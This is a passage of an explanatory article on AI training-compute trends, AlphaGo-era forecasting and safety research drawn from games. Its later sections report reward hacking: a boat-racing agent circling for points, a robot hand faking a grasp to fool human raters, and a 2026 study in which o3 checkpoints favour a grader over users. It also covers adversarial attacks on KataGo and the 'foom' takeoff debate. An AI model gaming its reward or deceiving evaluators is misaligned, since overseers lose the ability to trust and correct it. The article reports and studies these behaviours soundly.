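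Soon after the paper appeared, a reader objected online that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero did much to create the supposed large-scale trend. In the paper's data, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year. The reader thought DeepMind had simply been more willing to use large amounts of compute on Go than anyone had been on any other model. Sevilla replied that he was sympathetic to the view that both systems were off-trend. He added that removing them left the central estimate of the large-scale growth rate unchanged and made it much less noisy.

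That reply supports the estimated growth rate but weakens the case for a 2015 start date. Without the two systems, the group has very few members before 2018, and one of them is GNMT, whose compute total is partly a guess.

### Did companies start spending more?

Sevilla and colleagues treated large-scale models as a different kind of project mainly because of their cost. They quoted outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, and warned that all three were rough.

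These figures support the idea that AlphaGo Zero was exceptional, but they are an odd basis for claiming a lasting era of bigger budgets, because costs later fell. GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero for roughly an eighth of the price. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in 2025 that training Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, about the same as the estimate for AlphaGo Zero eight years earlier.

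The $35 million is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, and that each run used up only a fraction of that value. Both could be right if $35 million is what an outsider would have paid to rent the chips. Google makes its own chips, so DeepMind's actual cost was probably much lower.

OpenAI had dated a new phase to 2016 and explained it differently: self-play and other highly parallel methods, together with specialised chips, let researchers use far more hardware at once. The two explanations are compatible, because a company has little reason to pay for thousands of chips until it has a method that can use them. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't require a separate class of flagship projects, and anyone with the hardware could use the methods it names.

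### A gap that should have closed

The two growth rates in the 2022 paper cannot both last. The main trend doubles 12/5.7 ≈ 2.11 times a year and the large-scale trend 12/9.9 ≈ 1.21 times, so ordinary models catch up by about 0.89 doublings a year. A hundredfold gap is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings, and therefore closes in

6.64 / 0.89 ≈ 7.5 years

If the gap was a factor of 100 in September 2015, ordinary models would have caught up with the largest ones in early 2023. The paper's abstract gives a gap of 10 to 100 times, but its conclusion gives 100 to 1,000 times. The gap between its fitted lines narrows from about 1,300 times in 2016 to about 30 times in early 2022, so they would meet around 2027. Ordinary models can't overtake the largest, so at least one of the growth rates had to change.

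In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models since 2010, compared with 98 in the earlier paper. Compute for all notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, close to the old main trend. Epoch dropped the Z-score because it found it too sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute. It instead defined frontier models as those in the top ten by compute when released. Their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024, slowing to about 4.2 a year after 2018.

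Since 2018, training compute has grown at nearly the same rate at the frontier as in the field as a whole. The largest models still use far more compute than the average one, but the similar growth rates are what one would expect if they were the upper end of a single distribution. Epoch no longer fits a separate trend to the largest models, though it never states outright that the earlier one was a mistake.

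Epoch found a break in frontier growth, but growth was slower after it, and the best estimates date the break to 2018. The date is uncertain, and one version of the fit gives a range of September 2014 to June 2020, which includes AlphaGo's debut. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs of about 10²² FLOP began to require large dedicated clusters.

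Epoch excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred estimate as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the growth rate after the break to a factor of 3.3 a year.

As a further test against later models, the table projects training compute forward from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, using each published doubling time. The last row gives Epoch's estimates for the two largest models in its 2024 data.

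| Doubling time | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 5.7 months (main trend, 2022) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 9.9 months (large-scale trend, 2022) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

GPT-3 belonged to the large-scale group, so that group's 9.9-month trend should have predicted the compute of its successors best. The trend's prediction is too low by a factor of about seven or eight, while the main trend's is almost exactly right. That match is partly luck, given the errors in all these estimates, but the next two years of data did not follow the slower large-scale trend.

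The term "large-scale" has also changed meaning. In the 2022 paper, it describes models trained with unusually high compute for their date. In Epoch's work from 2024, including the report by Rahman and colleagues, it describes any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are large-scale only in the 2022 sense, while GPT-3 is large-scale in both. The fixed threshold is easier to apply, but it cannot define an era, because more and more ordinary models will exceed it as compute steadily grows.

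### A language model from 2014

The strongest remaining evidence for a break in 2015 is the jump in record training compute, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²¹. But Epoch's database now includes SNM-skip, a Google language model from December 2014. Its estimated compute nearly matches AlphaGo Fan's, so it fills much of that gap.

If the estimate for SNM-skip is right, even AlphaGo Lee, 13 months later, used only about six times as much compute as SNM-skip. That is a doubling about every five months, so growth at close to the main trend's pace is enough to explain the difference.

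It would be arbitrary to dismiss SNM-skip as an outlier but date an era from AlphaGo Fan, because both used far more compute than their contemporaries, by a similar margin. VGG, a leading image classifier from the same year as SNM-skip, used about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by OpenAI's count, and the speech system Deep Speech 2 used only 2.6 × 10¹⁹ a year later. The era could instead start in December 2014, though it would then begin with a language model rather than with Go. The simpler reading is that a few companies occasionally ran very large projects from 2014 on, and the rest of the field caught up with each of them in turn.

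Language models accounted for most of that catching up. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024. For the largest ones, growth slowed to about five times a year around mid-2020, once they had reached the frontier.

### Frontier compute since 2024

If training compute grew fourfold each year from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest models would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. Nobody outside the companies can check this properly. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough outside estimate of its training compute.

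Anthropic has released one of the few direct figures. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). That is at least 30 times below the extrapolated trend. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. These figures show that a model can reach the frontier with less compute than the old trend predicts, but one company's figures aren't enough to establish that frontier growth has slowed.

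Total computing capacity is still growing fast. Josh You of Epoch estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster, about fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This spending also covers experiments and running models for customers, so it can grow much faster than the compute used in any final training run.

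IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, not only to more compute, though he still considers compute an important foundation for AI research. If he is right, the size of a model's final training run is now a weaker indicator of its abilities than people tracking compute trends in 2018 and 2022 had reason to assume.

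## How did these systems change thinking about AI timelines and safety?

In its January 2016 paper announcing AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, DeepMind called the win a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Some specialists had expected it sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes Go programs, extrapolated from their past progress and predicted superhuman play in about four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most.

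On the forecasting site Metaculus, 131 people answered the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) and put the chance at 90%. But the question stayed open until March, five weeks after DeepMind's announcement, so the final figure may mostly reflect the news. Just before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on another site, Good Judgment Open, gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning.

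The best-known survey of the period, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), came too late to show what experts had expected of AlphaGo. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues questioned 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. They asked when AI would achieve the harder task of beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They guessed that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million. The median answer was 17.6 years, or early 2034.

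The surveyed researchers' median forecast was 6 years for StarCraft II and 8.8 years for the full set of Atari games. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games in 2020, which probably met the survey's definition, according to *Atari early*. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in StarCraft II in 2019, but the survey's definition required beating the best players at least half the time, and AlphaStar's ladder games didn't test that.

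### A leap or a faster climb?

AI Impacts estimated in *Trends in algorithmic progress* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap worth roughly one amateur rank. By 2011 the program Zen held a strong amateur rank of 5 dan, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap.

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasting, measures sudden advances in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by how many years of progress at the previous rate they equal. It treats ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity. The project examined 38 trends, mostly ones it thought likely to contain a discontinuity, and found discontinuities in 20. Chess programs showed none between 1984 and 2018. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts had listed Go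 as a particularly important case to check, but the study leaves it out.

DeepMind's own ratings allow a rough version of the missing measurement. Its 2016 paper equates 230 rating points with about one amateur rank.

| Program | Date | Rating | Gain in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | 3,144 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Mar 2016 | 3,739 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | Jan 2017 | 4,858 | 4.9 |
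| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 5,185 | 1.4 |

At the earlier pace of one rank a year, no single step amounts to ten years of progress, but together the AlphaGo programs gained about 14 ranks in two years, roughly seven times that pace. This looks more like a sudden acceleration than a single leap. The estimate is crude, because an amateur rank may not be worth 230 points at the top of the scale, and some of the gain came from hardware. On a single machine, the 2015 AlphaGo was rated 2,890, which cuts the first step to about four ranks.

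Progress in Go looks slow over a longer period. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to beating the world's best player.

Some researchers found the methods more striking than the speed. Victoria Krakovna told the Future of Life Institute, which she co-founded, that AlphaGo had combined the existing techniques of deep reinforcement learning and tree search. She thought general AI might need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed.

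### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an older argument about how fast AI could improve. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had debated whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change, with many people's inventions building on one another.

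In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to argue that accumulated human knowledge and a large market of specialised components should keep any single laboratory from getting far ahead of the others. AlphaGo Zero was built by one laboratory, used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge, and was both simpler and stronger than its predecessor. In two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional on equal terms to playing far beyond human level, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast. He also granted that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, but noted that humans had still needed centuries to learn it.

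Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his view, software that does many different things normally combines such tools in complicated ways, and most of the work is managing the complications. He therefore thought that one capable program with a simple design was very weak evidence about systems as broad as the world economy, and that the complexity of the broadest systems people managed to build would be better evidence. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

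Later systems provided some of the evidence Hanson had asked for, and much of it went against him. AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi within two months. GPT-3 mattered more, because a single network with a fairly simple design could do many language tasks without separate training for each. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that much of the argument about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hanson had told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that big, lumpy innovations with a large effect on performance could change his view. AlphaGo Zero's new network design, which added about 1,200 rating points, seems to be such an innovation, though only within Go.

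Hanson's predictions held up better on the role of shared knowledge and on how far a single project could get ahead. GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it relied mainly on the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had done without. Kokotajlo put GPT-3's lead over its rivals at only a year or two. In Go, others soon copied AlphaGo Zero's method, and in 2019 David Wu's free program KataGo overtook Facebook's copy with about a fiftieth of the compute. Simple methods have produced fast progress without putting one project far ahead of the rest.

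### Compute as a way to date advanced AI

OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate. OpenAI argued that even a reasonable chance of such rapid growth made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

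Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could keep up with the growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips could add three or four years, for an upper limit of about ten.

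Carey then worked out which milestones the trend would pass before the money ran out. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, assuming that an equally efficient learning algorithm could then learn what an 18-year-old has learned. Another was the compute needed to simulate a brain for nearly 300 years, which allowed for slower learning. Carey chose that length because AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass the version that beat Lee, and playing that many would take a person that long at an hour a game without a break. The table converts these estimates to FLOP.

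| Milestone | Compute (FLOP) | When the 2018 trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain for 18 years, lowest estimate | 2 × 10²² | Already passed |
| Brain for 18 years, median estimate | 6 × 10²⁶ | Within 3.5 years |
| Brain for 300 years, median estimate | 9 × 10²⁷ | 14 months later |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10⁴¹ or more | Not before the money ran out |

Carey guessed that general AI would need less compute than evolution but could arrive before or after the 300-year milestone. One reason to expect it earlier was that the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, seemed to need far fewer games than AlphaGo Zero. That comparison is doubtful because AlphaGo also generated about 30 million self-play games to train its value network.

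Training compute fell below the trend long before the trend became unaffordable. At the end of 2023, Gemini Ultra had used about a twelfth of the median estimate for the computation a human brain does in an 18-year childhood. The old trend would have passed the full estimate around 2021.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018), Ben Garfinkel thought the same data could be a reason to expect slower progress. People already had a rough idea of how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken 300,000 times more compute, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they might have assumed. Progress should also slow once companies could no longer afford to keep multiplying their spending.

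Garfinkel's argument depends on people judging accurately how far AI had come, which nobody could measure well in 2018. The lowest estimate in the table gives the argument some support, since AlphaGo Zero had used about nine times that much compute and learned only Go. But GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and learned to translate, answer questions and write simple programs. The abilities a system gains from a given amount of compute depend heavily on the training task, a factor missing from both Carey's milestones and Garfinkel's argument.

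Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", for the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of reasoning into a full forecast. Cotra assigned probabilities to several amounts of compute, from about 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution, and projected how algorithms, chip prices and budgets would change. The report's median forecast for AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved that date to about 2040.

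### From a bad score to human judgement

Games also gave safety researchers small, visible examples of problems that they had mostly discussed in theory. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored about 20% more than human players on average. The learning algorithm had worked well, but the designers had wrongly assumed that a high score meant a good race.

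One remedy is to learn the reward from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tried this on the seven Atari games from the first DQN paper. The program did not see the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each moment a reward that would explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

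P(1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's choices more probable, while ordinary reinforcement learning trains the player to earn the reward that model predicts. Both kinds of training run at the same time, so people also judge the new behaviour the player discovers.

With 5,500 comparisons per game, the programs learned to play most of the games, though often worse than programs trained on the real score. Human feedback worked better in the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded progress towards passing other cars before the program had passed any. In Q\*bert, the program did not get past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. When the team stopped collecting new comparisons during training, the Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

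OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models. For InstructGPT, in 2022, people ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. It then used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

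Training on human feedback works only as well as people can judge what they see. In a simulated grasping task, OpenAI's program learned to place a robot hand between the camera and an object so that the hand only appeared to be gripping the object. More capable systems could produce work whose faults are much harder to spot.

Paul Christiano saw a possible answer in AlphaGo Zero, whose network learns to imitate the results of its own search. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he compared this to a way of training an assistant. A trusted person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the assistant, and combines the answers. The result should be better than what the person or one copy could produce alone, just as search finds better moves than the raw network. The assistant then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats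 with the improved assistant. Yudkowsky used the same comparison to describe AlphaGo Zero's training.

Christiano hoped that the assistant would stay trustworthy as it became more capable, because a person guided every round. AlphaGo Zero is encouraging because it shows that such a loop can keep improving over millions of games. But the rules of Go determine who won each game, and training on those results corrects the network's mistakes. No comparable rules determine whether an answer about economic policy is right, so a small error in one round could become part of the training data for the next.

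### Losing to a weak opponent

Self-play can leave serious weaknesses in a program even when the rules of the game determine the winner exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late.

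People can also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo program. The attacking program also won a few percent of its games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training against them.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They trained a new attacker against each:

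| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some defences stopped the attacks already used against KataGo, but new attackers found variations, most of them still based on rings. The second defence resembles AlphaStar's league of exploiters, but it helped less than the league's success might suggest. These results matter for safety because Go should be an easy case, with fixed rules, a clear winner and programs far above human level, yet a high average standard of play gave little protection against an opponent that searched for mistakes.

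### Reinforcement learning returns

For several years after GPT-3, developers used most of the compute for large language models to train them to predict text, and a comparatively small amount to train them on human preferences afterwards. That began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

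DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, described a similar method in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model tried each problem several times, simple rules checked the final answers, and training made the better attempts more likely. The model's score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Despite its name, R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero, because the model had first learned from a vast amount of human text. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but could not get it to keep improving the model. It avoided a learned reward model for R1-Zero because the language model might exploit it, much as the boat had exploited its score.

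Unlike the boat program, a language model can also have information about how people will grade it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes models act on such information. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. The researchers had planted the beliefs, and the result comes from one run, so it does not establish how often released models behave this way. But it suggests that correcting a faulty score may not be enough if training also teaches a model to look for whatever the grader will reward.
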